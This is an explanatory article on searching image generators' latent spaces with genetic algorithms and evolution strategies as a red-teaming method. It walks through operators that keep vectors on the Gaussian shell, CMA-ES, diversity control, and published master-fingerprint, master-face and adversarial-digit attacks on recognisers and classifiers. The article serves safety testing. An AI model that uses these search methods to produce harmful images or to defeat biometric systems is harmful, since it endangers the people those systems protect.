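# Genetic-algorithm search of an image generator's latent space as a red-teaming method

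## What does it mean to search a generator's latent space for harmful outputs?

An image generator is a computer model that turns a list of numbers, often together with a short text, into a picture. The list is the latent vector, and the set of all possible lists is the latent space. Ordinarily, software draws the latent vector at random, so two people who type the same request get different pictures.

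A latent-space search tries many latent vectors, rates the picture each one produces, and uses the ratings, rather than random draws, to decide which vectors to try next. A genetic algorithm does this by keeping a population of vectors and breeding new ones from those with the highest ratings. If the rating measures how harmful a picture looks, the search looks for harmful pictures that the generator can make but rarely does. The tester must be able to set the latent vector but does not need access to the generator's weights.

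### Generators, latent vectors and seeds

A generator can be written as a function G that takes a latent vector z and outputs an image G(z). *EvolGAN* (2020), an early work on improving generated images by search, uses this simple form. Many generators also take a text prompt c, so the image is G(z, c). Two families of generator differ mainly in how large z is and how the generator processes it.

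A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, it works alone and produces an image in a single pass. Its input, the latent vector, is short. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained GANs that generate fingerprints from 100 numbers. Nobody knows beforehand what each number does, and the only way to find out is to change it and look at the picture.

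A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. Latent diffusion models do this on a compressed form of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely studied text-to-image model, starts from a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, or 16,384 in total, according to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024). This initial noise is the latent vector. (Researchers also call the compressed image at the end of the process a "latent", but it is a different object.) The prompt steers every denoising step. Some sampling procedures add fresh noise along the way, but with a deterministic procedure, the initial noise and the prompt together determine the picture, so a search can treat the whole process as one function.

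The prior is the distribution from which software ordinarily draws latent vectors. For both families it is usually a standard Gaussian, in which each number comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A seed is the integer that starts the computer's random-number generator, so the same seed always gives the same latent vector. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023) instead uses "seed" for the latent vector itself. The difference matters for a search because a small change to a latent vector usually changes the picture a little, while two neighbouring integers give unrelated vectors and pictures.

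### Why one output in a million matters

Suppose a generator draws handwritten digits and a tester wants to know whether it ever draws a 7. The digit 7 is the target class, the kind of output the search is meant to find. A second model, the scoring classifier, scores each image by how strongly it resembles a 7. The base rate, p, is the probability that one ordinary draw from the prior yields a 7. In a safety test, the target class might be graphic violence, with the score and base rate defined in the same way.

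If an output has base rate p, the chance of it appearing at least once in n independent random draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, 1,000 draws give a 0.1% chance, a million give a 63% chance, and a tester who wants 95% needs about three million. Most tests use far fewer draws than that, even though most deployments generate far more images. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, an output with a base rate of one in a million would appear about 4,000 times a week. This figure is only an illustration, since a base rate belongs to a particular prompt or mix of prompts, and commercial services place filters around the generator.

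Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the same gap in more detail for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that handles a million queries, they argue, has to be tested with one-in-a-million failures in mind. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer and extrapolated from the worst few. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the misuse cases. These results don't automatically apply to image generators, but there too, rare failures become more likely to appear as the number of queries grows.

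*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) distinguishes rare failures across inputs, where most requests are safe but a few unusual ones are not, from rare failures across the outputs for a single input, where the same request usually gets a safe answer but occasionally gets a harmful one. For an image generator, changing the prompt varies the input, while changing the latent vector varies the output for a given prompt.

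Most safety testing of image generators explores the prompts. Such testing is called red-teaming, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge in which volunteers wrote innocent-looking prompts and picked out any harmful images that came back. The first round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompt and image. Each prompt returned up to 12 images from five models, an average of two or three per model. This is a good way to find prompts that fail often, but it would nearly always miss a prompt that produces a harmful image once in a thousand tries.

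Companies' own tests have a similar emphasis. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a test in which OpenAI ran prompts written to provoke forbidden images through its complete system, including filters. An unsafe image got past every safeguard for 1.09% of the prompts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. OpenAI warns that these figures do not represent how often such prompts arise in real traffic. They also don't measure how often an ordinary prompt produces an unsafe image because of an unlucky noise sample. A latent-space search can address that question by holding an ordinary prompt fixed and varying only the noise.

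### Testing a classifier and testing a generator

The loop of generating, scoring and selecting has two quite different uses, and the difference lies in which model is on trial.

In the digit example, suppose the search returns a picture that the scoring classifier rates 0.97 for "7" but that a person sees as a smudge. Someone testing the classifier has succeeded, because the picture exposes a mistake in the classifier. For someone testing the generator, it is a false alarm, because the generator has not drawn a 7. If the picture is instead a clean 7, only the person testing the generator has a finding, because the classifier was right.

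Most published work that uses the loop to find faults looks for them in the classifier. Bontrager and colleagues searched their generator's 100 latent numbers for fingerprint images that commercial matching software would accept as belonging to many different people. With the software set so that it should wrongly match 0.1% of pairs, one of their images matched 23% of the people in the dataset. The weakness was in how the software matched small partial prints. The generator supplied realistic fingerprints, and the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

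*SINVAD* (2020) similarly uses a genetic algorithm to produce difficult test cases for an image classifier. It starts from the latent code of a real test image and evolves variants, favouring those that change the classifier's output but keep the picture close to the original. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves the latent vectors of a GAN to find images that several classifiers misclassify.

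Most existing searches that concern the generator's own output look for better pictures. *EvolGAN* searches near a random starting vector for a version of the same image with a higher quality score. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) does something comparable with diffusion models and finds that evolutionary search beats random search on four reward scores after 15 steps. The code needs only a small change to score harm instead of beauty or prompt-matching, but the search problem changes more. A search for quality usually aims to modestly improve a typical picture, whereas a safety search may be looking for something the generator almost never produces.

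In the closest existing test of a generator for unwanted content, Rusanovsky and colleagues examined versions of Stable Diffusion from which developers had tried to erase a concept, such as churches, parachutes or the style of Van Gogh. With full access to the model's weights, they took existing pictures of the erased concept and worked backwards to latent vectors that would reproduce them. They found such vectors across nine erasure methods, and these were about as probable under the prior as the vectors for unrelated pictures. So unwanted content can survive in ordinary parts of the latent space. However, their technique starts with the target picture, which a genetic algorithm does not have. The result also doesn't show how often a random draw from the prior would land on one of these vectors.

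### The Gaussian shell

A search can pick any vector, including ones the prior would never produce. Whether a vector is a plausible draw from the prior depends first on its length, or norm, which is its distance from the origin (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

The norm of a Gaussian vector is predictable when the vector has many entries. Each squared entry averages 1, so the sum of d of them averages d, and the norm is close to √d. The sum has a standard deviation of √(2d), and taking the square root shrinks this to about 0.7 whatever the value of d. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) gives the mean norm more exactly as about √(d − ½).

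For a GAN with 128 latent numbers, the mean norm is therefore about 11.3, and 95% of draws fall between roughly 9.9 and 12.7. For Stable Diffusion, which has 16,384, the mean norm is 128, and 95% of draws fall between about 126.6 and 129.4. Nearly all latent vectors that the generator receives lie in this thin band, called the Gaussian shell. Probability density is highest at the origin, but draws almost never land near it because there is so little volume there compared with farther out.

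Samuel and colleagues moved a Stable Diffusion latent vector off the shell by changing its norm but not its direction. The images got worse as the norm rose further above or fell further below 128, probably because almost no other norms occurred during training.

A search can easily leave the shell by accident. The average of two independent latent vectors has a norm of about √(d/2). For Stable Diffusion this is 90.5, more than 50 standard deviations below the usual 128. A genetic algorithm that combines parents by plain averaging would soon give the generator inputs that no user will ever send, and a harmful picture found that way might have no bearing on ordinary use.

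### What a useful test must show

A discovered image counts as evidence about the generator only if it is actually harmful, not just scored as harmful by the classifier. The search can raise the score by finding images that mislead the classifier, so the test needs an independent check. Quaye and colleagues had five trained annotators judge every submission to their challenge, but they acknowledge that what counts as a safety failure is still partly subjective.

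The generator must also be able to produce the image in ordinary use, with a latent vector that the prior could plausibly supply and, if there is a prompt, a prompt that people would plausibly type. Even then, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". A genetic algorithm concentrates on latent vectors that score well, so the share of hits in its final population does not measure the base rate. For example, 90 of the 100 final vectors may yield the target class even when the base rate is one in a million.

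Finally, the search has to need fewer images than random search, which draws latent vectors from the prior and keeps the image with the highest score. If each draw has probability p of producing the target output, random search needs 1/p images on average to find it. When p is one in a million, that takes about 69 days of making images one after another at six seconds each, the best speed OpenAI gives for its fast model. A genetic algorithm with 100 vectors and 50 generations makes 5,000 images. If it reliably reached the target, it would need one two-hundredth as many images as random search. For an output that turns up once in a thousand draws, the same run would make five times as many images as random search needs on average.

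## How does the genetic algorithm search work, step by step?

In each generation, the genetic algorithm scores its population of latent vectors and replaces most of them with offspring of the higher-scoring ones. A vector's fitness, the number the search is meant to raise, usually comes from the scoring classifier's output for the image generated from that vector. If the generator takes a prompt, the prompt stays fixed.

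Clare and Correia (2023) describe a complete search of this kind, GLASSE, in *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*. GLASSE's generator is a GAN that produces images of handwritten digits from 128 latent numbers and a label specifying the digit. They used the search to find images that a separate classifier mislabels.

### The loop

The version below keeps every operation consistent with a standard Gaussian prior.

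```
Inputs: generator G, fixed prompt c, fitness F, population size N,
        generations T, tournament size k, mutation step b, threshold t

P = N latent vectors drawn from the prior
generate and score an image for every vector in P

repeat up to T times:
    new = [highest-scoring vector in P]              (elite)
    while new has fewer than N vectors:
        x = best of k random members of P            (tournament)
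        y = best of k random members of P            (tournament)
        w = for each entry, x's or y's by coin toss  (crossover)
        e = fresh vector drawn from the prior
        w = sqrt(1 - b^2) * w + b * e                (mutation)
        add w to new
    generate and score images for the N - 1 new vectors
    P = new
    stop if the best score exceeds t

return every vector, image and score
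```

Testing the first population is a small random search. If one in a hundred random vectors produces a picture of the target class, a population of 100 will include at least one such picture 63% of the time, and the search may succeed before anything has evolved. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, instead take one vector whose picture a classifier labels correctly and build the population from slight variations of it. This suits their aim of finding a small change that causes a misclassification, but it confines the early search to vectors close to the original.

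A tournament picks k vectors at random and keeps the one with the highest score. GLASSE uses k = 3, so in a population of 100 the best vector wins about three tournaments in every hundred, while a vector in the middle of the ranking wins less than one. The elite is the group of top vectors that pass unchanged into the next generation. GLASSE keeps one. The best score cannot fall as long as the same vector always gives the same picture. If the generator adds fresh noise during sampling, an elite vector may have scored well by chance, so the tester should generate its picture again.

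Crossover combines two parents to make a child. GLASSE picks two random cut points and swaps the section between them, while Maryam and colleagues use a single cut. The pseudocode takes each entry from either parent with equal probability, which is called uniform crossover. Mutation then changes the child slightly, so the search can reach values that neither parent had.

With 100 vectors, 40 generations and an elite of one, a GLASSE run makes up to 4,060 different images. A tester who wants to know how many images the search needs can stop at the first confirmed hit, but one who wants a variety of hits should use the whole budget unless the search stalls. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, a tutorial on a related algorithm, Hansen (2016) recommends stopping when the best score has not changed for 10 + 30n/λ generations, where n is the number of latent numbers and λ is the number of candidates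 per generation. For 128 numbers and 100 candidates, this is 49 generations, which is longer than an entire GLASSE run, and a genetic algorithm often stalls sooner than that.

### Choosing the fitness

The simplest fitness score is the classifier's probability for the target class. Early in a search for a rare output, most of these probabilities are very close to zero. Suppose the target is a 7 and two smudges score 0.00001 and 0.0001. These probabilities differ by only 0.00009, but their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −11.5 and −9.2, a difference of 2.3. Using log-odds doesn't change the result of a tournament, because it preserves the order of the scores, but it does matter if the algorithm picks parents in proportion to their scores, or if the tester averages several scores or subtracts a penalty. Log-odds also help at the top of the range, where single-precision arithmetic rounds any probability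 above about 0.99999997 to 1 and the best candidates tie.

The word "logit" can mean these log-odds or the classifier's raw output for one class before it converts its outputs to probabilities. A class's raw output can rise while those for other classes rise faster, so it may rank pictures differently from the log-odds. Maryam and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising a margin, which is the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any other class. A negative margin means the classifier has mislabelled the picture. Someone looking for a 7 would instead maximise the probability of "7" minus the highest probability of any other class.

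GLASSE searches for pictures with a particular loss instead of the maximum loss. Its fitness is 1 − |L − 0.5|, where L is the loss (a measure of error) of the GAN's own discriminator on the picture. Clare and Correia chose 0.5 to get pictures on the border between real and fake. However, if L is the binary cross-entropy they used to train the GAN, a discriminator that gives real and fake equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss of 0.5 means it gives the correct answer a probability of about 61%. A target value can also be useful with a scoring classifier, since scores beyond a target of 0.9, for example, don't increase fitness.

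A third option is to subtract a penalty when a vector strays from the prior. The prior's own log-density is a poor choice for this, because the density is highest at the origin and the penalty would pull vectors inward, away from the Gaussian shell. It is better to penalise distance from the shell, for instance with

F(z) = s(z) − a·q², where q = (‖z‖² − d)/√(2d).

Here s is the classifier's score, d is the number of entries in the latent vector, and q is the number of standard deviations between the vector's squared norm and its average under the prior. With a = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.04 for a vector two standard deviations from the average, but 0.49 for one seven away. For penalties of this general kind, Hansen advises choosing the weight so that differences in the penalty are similar in size to differences in the score.

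None of these choices helps if every candidate gets the same score, because selection is then random. Hansen treats such flat fitness as a reason to stop and reconsider the scoring. The fingerprint search by Bontrager and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Its fitness score is the number of people a fingerprint matches, so a small change to the vector often leaves that number unchanged.

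### Which operators stay on the Gaussian shell

Each entry of a vector drawn from the prior has variance 1, so an operator that changes this variance moves the vector off the shell. The table gives each entry's variance after one operation on unrelated parents from the prior, along with the typical norm for d = 128.

| Operation | Variance per entry | Typical norm at d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap entries between parents | 1 | 11.3 |
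| Average the parents, (x + y)/2 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Add the parents and divide by √2 | 1 | 11.3 |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 1.25 | 12.6 |
| Mutate with GLASSE's settings | 1.9 | 15.6 |
| Apply the safe mutation, √(1 − b²) z + b e | 1 | 11.3 |

Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* that swapping entries between parents produces a child distributed exactly like a fresh draw. Each entry is a standard Gaussian number whichever parent supplies it, and the coin toss that picks the parent does not depend on the entry's value. The child's entries also remain independent of one another. The same reasoning covers one-point and two-point crossover, provided that the algorithm chooses the cut points independently of the entries' values.

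Averaging two unrelated parent vectors halves the variance and so divides the norm by √2. Dividing their sum by √2 instead of 2 preserves the norm, but it would make the child of two identical parents √2 times too long. If the parents have correlation r, the correct divisor is √(2 + 2r). Plain averaging therefore shrinks the child vector most in early generations, when the parents have little in common.

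Adding noise has the opposite effect. If the noise has standard deviation s, each entry's variance rises to 1 + s², and the average squared norm rises by s²√(d/2) standard deviations, so the same mutation stands out more in a vector with more entries. Jajal and colleagues typically use s ≈ 0.1 in their genetic algorithm to keep offspring near the shell. One such mutation raises the average squared norm of a 128-number vector by 0.08 standard deviations, but that of a 16,384-number Stable Diffusion vector by 0.9. After 15 generations of these mutations, if selection did nothing to offset them, the Stable Diffusion vector's norm would rise from 128 to about 137. The picture might still look normal, but that norm is 13 standard deviations above the average for ordinary use.

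### A mutation that preserves the prior

The remedy is to shrink the old vector slightly before adding the noise. Let z be a vector from the prior and e an independent fresh one, and look for a mutation of the form

z′ = a z + b e.

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian. Each entry of z′ has mean 0 and variance a² + b². For the variance to be 1, a must equal √(1 − b²), which gives

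z′ = √(1 − b²) z + b e, with b between 0 and 1.

The entries remain independent, so z′ has the same distribution as z. When b = 0, the vector doesn't change, and when b = 1, the mutation replaces it with a fresh draw.

Statisticians use this formula in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a probability distribution by proposing random steps and accepting some of them. In *MCMC Methods for Functions*, Cotter, Roberts and colleagues (2012) compared it with plain added noise on the problem of inferring a fluid's initial motion from later observations. They represented the flow on finer and finer grids, each requiring more numbers. Plain added noise needed smaller steps at each refinement to keep the same acceptance rate, while the shrink-and-add formula worked with one step size at every resolution.

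The size of b determines how closely a child resembles its parent. *Computationally efficient sampling methods for sparsity promoting hierarchical Bayesian models* (2023) gives the correlation between the old and new vectors as √(1 − b²), which is 0.995 for b = 0.1 and 0.87 for b = 0.5. Repeated mutation lowers the correlation further. After 50 mutations without crossover or selection, a vector's correlation with its ancestor is 0.78 for b = 0.1 and only 0.09 for b = 0.3.

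The formula also corrects vectors that have left the shell. If a vector's squared norm exceeds d, one mutation multiplies the expected excess by 1 − b². If the squared norm is below d, the expected shortfall shrinks by the same factor.

But the guarantee applies only to the mutation. Selection keeps vectors because of what their images depict, so the survivors are no longer a random sample from the prior, even if each has an ordinary norm. (Rare-event splitting, a technique for estimating small probabilities, can use the same mutation with a selection rule that accounts for this.) An ordinary norm also doesn't prove that a vector is plausible. In Stable Diffusion, a vector with one entry of 128 and 16,383 zeros sits in the middle of the shell, but the prior would never produce it.

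### The GLASSE settings worked through

GLASSE mutates every child it creates. Each of the child's 128 numbers has a 10% chance of changing. To change a number, DEAP, the Python library that GLASSE uses, adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 to the existing value.

The mutation changes 12.8 numbers on average. The noise added to each number is independent of its value, so it raises the number's expected square by 3² = 9. The total increase of 12.8 × 9 = 115.2 takes the expected squared norm from 128 to about 243. Under the prior, the squared norm has a standard deviation of √(2 × 128) = 16, so a single mutation raises the expected value by 7.2 standard deviations.

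Individual children vary widely, because some mutations happen to change few numbers or add little to them. Still, only a few in a hundred would land within two standard deviations of the prior's average. If nothing held the growth back, the expected squared norm would reach about 4,700 after 40 generations, for a norm of about 69, six times the usual 11.3. Selection may restrain this if distant vectors give pictures that score badly. How much it does so depends on the fitness, and GLASSE's fitness includes no term for the norm. (Clare and Correia do report some images of noise among their finds, which they attribute to the classifier's limitations.)

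The algorithm can keep the distribution unchanged by redrawing the selected tenth of the numbers from the prior instead of adding noise to them. The child then has a correlation of about 0.9 with its parent. For a gentler mutation, the algorithm can apply the shrink-and-add formula to the selected numbers only.

Two other common safeguards are weaker. Maryam and colleagues clamp each latent number to the range observed during the generator's training. This rules out extreme single entries, but the vector can still be far too long. With limits of −4 and 4, for example, its norm could reach four times the usual value. The other safeguard rescales every child to norm √d, which corrects the length but not other unusual features, such as a few very large entries.

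### CMA-ES

An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution instead of a fixed population. It draws candidates from the distribution, scores them, and adjusts the distribution to make the better ones more likely. The best-known example is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still describes as the state of the art among evolution strategies.

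CMA-ES draws each candidate as m + σy, where m is the centre of the search, σ is the overall step size and y is a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix C. This matrix records which latent numbers should vary together, and by how much. After scoring the candidates, the algorithm makes three adjustments:

- It moves m to a weighted average of the better half of the candidates.
- It changes C so that the directions of recent successful steps become more likely.
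- It raises σ if successive moves of the centre point the same way, and lowers it if they cancel out.

Only the ranking of the scores matters, as in a tournament. Bontrager and colleagues chose CMA-ES because their score changes in steps and because the layers of a GAN mix its latent numbers, so changing one at a time is inefficient. They ran the algorithm for three days per fingerprint.

The drawback is the size of C, which has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries. That is 8,256 for 128 latent numbers and about 134 million for Stable Diffusion's 16,384. Hansen gives the algorithm's own computing time per candidate as roughly 3(n + 5)² × 10⁻⁸ seconds on a Pentium 4, an early-2000s processor. For Stable Diffusion that is about eight seconds, and current hardware would need much less. The number of images needed to learn C is a larger obstacle. Hansen's default learning rates fall roughly as 1/n²,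 which implies that C needs about 2n² images to change substantially. That is about 33,000 images for 128 latent numbers and more than 500 million for 16,384. In any practical search of diffusion noise, C would barely move from its starting value, and CMA-ES would adapt little more than its centre and step size.

CMA-ES is a good choice when the latent vector has up to a few hundred numbers and the search can use tens of thousands of images. For longer vectors, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) uses a limited-memory variant whose time and storage grow as n log n instead of n², where n is the length of the vector. The method also trains a small neural network during the search to predict which candidates will score well. It draws more candidates than it needs and mostly evaluates the promising ones, so it needs fewer images, which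 helps when each image takes a lot of compute.

### Natural evolution strategies

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, derive the adjustment of the distribution from a single objective. If π(z | θ) is the search distribution and θ its parameters, the objective is the average fitness of a draw, J(θ). The algorithm estimates the slope of J from λ scored candidates:

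∇J ≈ (1/λ) Σ F(z_k) ∇ log π(z_k | θ).

The slope is with respect to the search distribution's parameters, so the method still needs no gradients from the generator or the classifier. For the centre m of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, each candidate z_k contributes F(z_k)(z_k − m)/σ² to the slope, so the centre moves towards candidates with high scores.

Following this slope directly makes the search overshoot as it closes in on a good solution, because a typical step grows as σ shrinks. The natural gradient fixes this by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the parameters. Wierstra and colleagues also replace raw scores with values based on rank, so that one outlier can't dominate.

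A full covariance matrix again requires a lot of computation. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) notes that the leading full-matrix version was at first limited to a few hundred dimensions. The separable version, SNES, keeps only a centre and a standard deviation for each latent number, so the computation grows in proportion to d. SNES can't model correlations between latent numbers, but it is practical for diffusion noise.

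Both CMA-ES and natural evolution strategies can easily leave the shell. If the search starts from the prior, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, the centre then moves to a weighted average of good candidates, which has a smaller norm than the candidates themselves. With 128 latent numbers and Hansen's default of 18 candidates, the first update puts the centre at a norm of about 4.9. As the distribution narrows around a centre this close to 0, the candidates end up well inside the shell. Jajal and colleagues had a similar problem with natural evolution strategies, and the images became much worse within a few steps. They solved it by centring the search on a random vector from the prior and giving it a small initial spread, but this means each run begins in one small region.

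Rescaling the candidates instead could cause problems, because Hansen warns that simple repairs can disrupt the step-size control in CMA-ES. He suggests giving the original candidate the repaired one's score, with a penalty for the distance between them. In a latent-space search, this would mean generating the picture from the rescaled vector and subtracting from its score a penalty that grows with the amount of rescaling.

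### Searching over rotations

Jajal and colleagues also describe a search that keeps one noise vector z from the prior and looks for a rotation Q, so that the generator receives Qz. Rotations preserve length, so every candidate has the same norm as z and the search cannot leave the shell.

A random change to a rotation matrix usually produces a matrix that is not a rotation. The search therefore works on an unrestricted matrix A and uses QR decomposition, a standard factorisation, to extract a length-preserving matrix Q, which may include a reflection. Any search algorithm can supply A, including an evolution strategy that would otherwise drift.

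Rotation takes a lot of computation, since a full matrix for Stable Diffusion has 268 million entries for every candidate. Rotating small blocks of the vector separately takes much less, but each block then keeps its original norm, so the search can't reach some vectors on the shell. Rotation makes most sense when the search algorithm has no prior-preserving operators. A genetic algorithm with coordinate swapping and the safe mutation gets most of the benefit with almost no extra computation.

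### Loss of diversity

Selection gradually fills the population with relatives of a few early winners. Suppose 100 vectors compete in tournaments of three and the winners pass on unchanged copies. The best vector starts with 1% of the population, and its expected share after each generation is 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is its previous share. It would hold about 3%, 9%, 24%, 56% and 91% after the first five generations. Tournaments of two take eight generations to reach a similar level, and tournaments of eight take three. Crossover and mutation slow this process but do not prevent it.

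Jajal and colleagues tested tournaments of two, four and eight with 16 vectors and found that the spread of scores collapsed faster with larger tournaments. Their genetic algorithm improved quickly and then levelled off, while the evolution strategy SNES kept a moderate spread and continued to improve. They recommend genetic algorithms for short searches and evolution strategies for long ones.

Loss of diversity causes two problems for a safety test. The search may settle on a mediocre picture and never reach the target class. If it does reach the class, the final population may be 100 versions of the same 7, which amount to one finding. The average correlation between latent vectors is a simple way to detect the loss. Unrelated vectors of 128 numbers usually have a correlation between −0.18 and 0.18, so an average near 1 means that the population is mostly copies.

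The simplest remedy is to restart with a new population. If one run has a 30% chance of finding the target class, five independent runs have an 83% chance. Hansen recommends restarting with a larger population each time, which makes the search slower but less likely to get stuck. Unlike a single long run, independent runs also show how reliably the search succeeds.

Another remedy is to increase mutation when progress stops. Maryam and colleagues double the mutation step after every iteration without improvement and reset it when the score improves. Ten unsuccessful iterations in a row multiply the step by 1,024, and adding noise with a step that large could move vectors far outside the shell. With the safe mutation, the tester can raise b without this risk, because even the maximum, b = 1, produces a fresh draw from the prior.

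Niching makes similar candidates compete with one another instead of with the whole population. One method, fitness sharing, divides a candidate's score by the number of candidates close to it, so candidates in crowded regions score lower. Measuring closeness between pictures usually works better than measuring it between latent vectors, because nearly all unrelated latent vectors are about the same distance apart (√(2d) for vectors of d numbers, or 16 when d is 128). Friedlander and colleagues do something comparable across successive searches. They look for a face image that a recognition system will accept as many different people, remove the people it matches from the dataset, and search again for a face that matches the remaining people. Someone testing a digit generator could similarly find one style of 7, exclude pictures that resemble it, and repeat the search.

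An archive can preserve variety within a single run. MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) divides possible pictures into cells by features the tester chooses. For the digit 7, these might be slant and stroke thickness, with ten ranges each, which gives 100 cells. Each cell stores the highest-scoring vector found for it so far. The algorithm picks parents from the occupied cells, creates a child vector, and measures the features and score of its picture. It stores the child in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring vector. An upright, thin 7 therefore can't be replaced by a slanted, thick one, even if the slanted one scores higher. Clare and Correia cite earlier work that used MAP-Elites alongside a genetic algorithm to find diverse pictures in a GAN's latent space.

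The archive needs a reliable way to measure the chosen features, and it spreads the image budget over many cells. The number of filled cells depends partly on how finely the tester divides the features, so 40 filled cells out of 100 do not mean the generator has 40 separate faults.

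## What has evolutionary latent search found in experiments?

In tests of classifiers, evolutionary latent search usually finds images that the classifier mislabels, although human reviewers reject many of them. In more recent work on improving the images from diffusion models, a genetic algorithm modestly outperforms random search. None of these studies tries to make a generator produce harmful images.

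### Fingerprints and faces

Bontrager and colleagues tested evolved fingerprints against VeriFinger, a commercial matching program. Their dataset held 12 partial prints from each of 720 people. They used half of the people in the search and the other half to test whether an evolved print would also match strangers. With the software set to a false match rate of 0.1%, the best print matched 29.4% of the people used in the search and 22.5% of the others. An ordinary print would match about 1.2% of people, assuming its comparisons with each person's 12 prints are independent. At a stricter setting of 0.01%, the best print matched 6.9% of the people used in the search but only 1.1% of the others (four of 360).

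The experiment had no random-search baseline, so nobody knows how good a print three days of random draws would have produced. Part of the success came from the generator, since random draws from it matched about twice as often as real prints. Bontrager and colleagues also compared their prints with those from an earlier hill-climbing method, which edited a list of ridge features instead of an image. A single print from that method matched 6.6% of people at the 0.1% setting, which was worse than the evolved print, but it did slightly better than the evolved print at the strictest setting.

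The evolved prints were usually less effective against other software. At the 0.1% setting, a print evolved against VeriFinger matched 2.8% of people with the open-source program Bozorth3 and 3.6% with the commercial program Innovatrics. Another print, from a GAN trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23.1% with Bozorth3 but 0.8% with Innovatrics.

Some evolved latent vectors were also far from the prior, with an average value more than three standard deviations from zero. If all 100 entries were three standard deviations from zero, the vector's norm would be 30 instead of the usual 10. This hardly matters to an attacker, who can present any image to a fingerprint reader, but it would undermine a test of the generator.

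*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) applied evolutionary latent search to face recognisers. It used CMA-ES to search the latent vectors of StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic portraits. Each search ran for 1,000 iterations with 22 candidates per iteration, or 22,000 images in total. One evolved face raised a recogniser's false match rate from 3.3% to 34.7% on people who were not used in the search.

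Success depended heavily on how much the attacker knew. Nguyen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the evolved face had a higher false match rate than ordinary faces. By this lenient measure, 9 of 12 attacks succeeded when the target had the same architecture and training data as the recogniser used in the search and the faces came from the same database. When the architecture, training data and database all differed, 1 of 48 succeeded.

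The eight main evolved faces were all male, and most were either elderly men or boys. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that recognisers are poor at telling apart people from groups with few training examples, so one face can match many people in such a group. When they ran the search on women's faces only, it produced female faces.

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) reported that fewer than ten evolved faces could together match over 40% of the people in a standard dataset, for each of three face recognisers. The result attracted attention because the attacker needs no picture of the victim.

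*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) then tested the published faces from both teams on six newer recognisers. At a false match rate of 0.1%, an average evolved face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, compared with 17% to 22% in the work by Shmelkin and colleagues. The new figures were low even on the dataset both teams used in their searches, so the change of recogniser probably explains most of the drop.

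The retest shows that these particular faces transfer poorly. Newer recognisers could still have master faces of their own, because Terhörst and colleagues did not run a new search against them. Friedlander and colleagues later generated faces for more recent recognisers and added tests on a more racially diverse dataset.

### Digits and everyday objects

Clare and Correia used GLASSE to test digit classifiers. They ran it 15 times on all ten digits and produced 40,000 images per run. An image became a candidate if the GAN's discriminator had a loss between 0.49 and 0.51 and an independent classifier mislabelled it with more than 50% confidence. The average run yielded 616 candidates, about 1.5% of the images. Of these, 82% also misled a second classifier, and 83% misled a third that had a defence against such attacks.

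The classifiers may agree so often because the images exploit a weakness they share, or because the generator drew the wrong digit. If the generator is asked for a 3 but draws an 8, every good classifier will appear to make a mistake. Clare and Correia found some wrong digits among the candidates, along with images of noise. They consider both rare, based on a map that places similar images close together, but they give no count by human reviewers.

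The number of mislabelled images rose over the generations, although GLASSE's fitness function doesn't reward mislabelling. A plausible explanation is that its large mutations moved the search away from the prior. Comparing the results with 40,000 random draws would help settle this, but the study has no such baseline.

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* reports success rates of up to 35% on handwritten digits and 75% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Its fitness function favors images for which the classifier gives the requested class a low probability and its top two choices nearly equal probabilities. The searches used populations of 50 or 100 for 400 generations, with 30 runs for each class.

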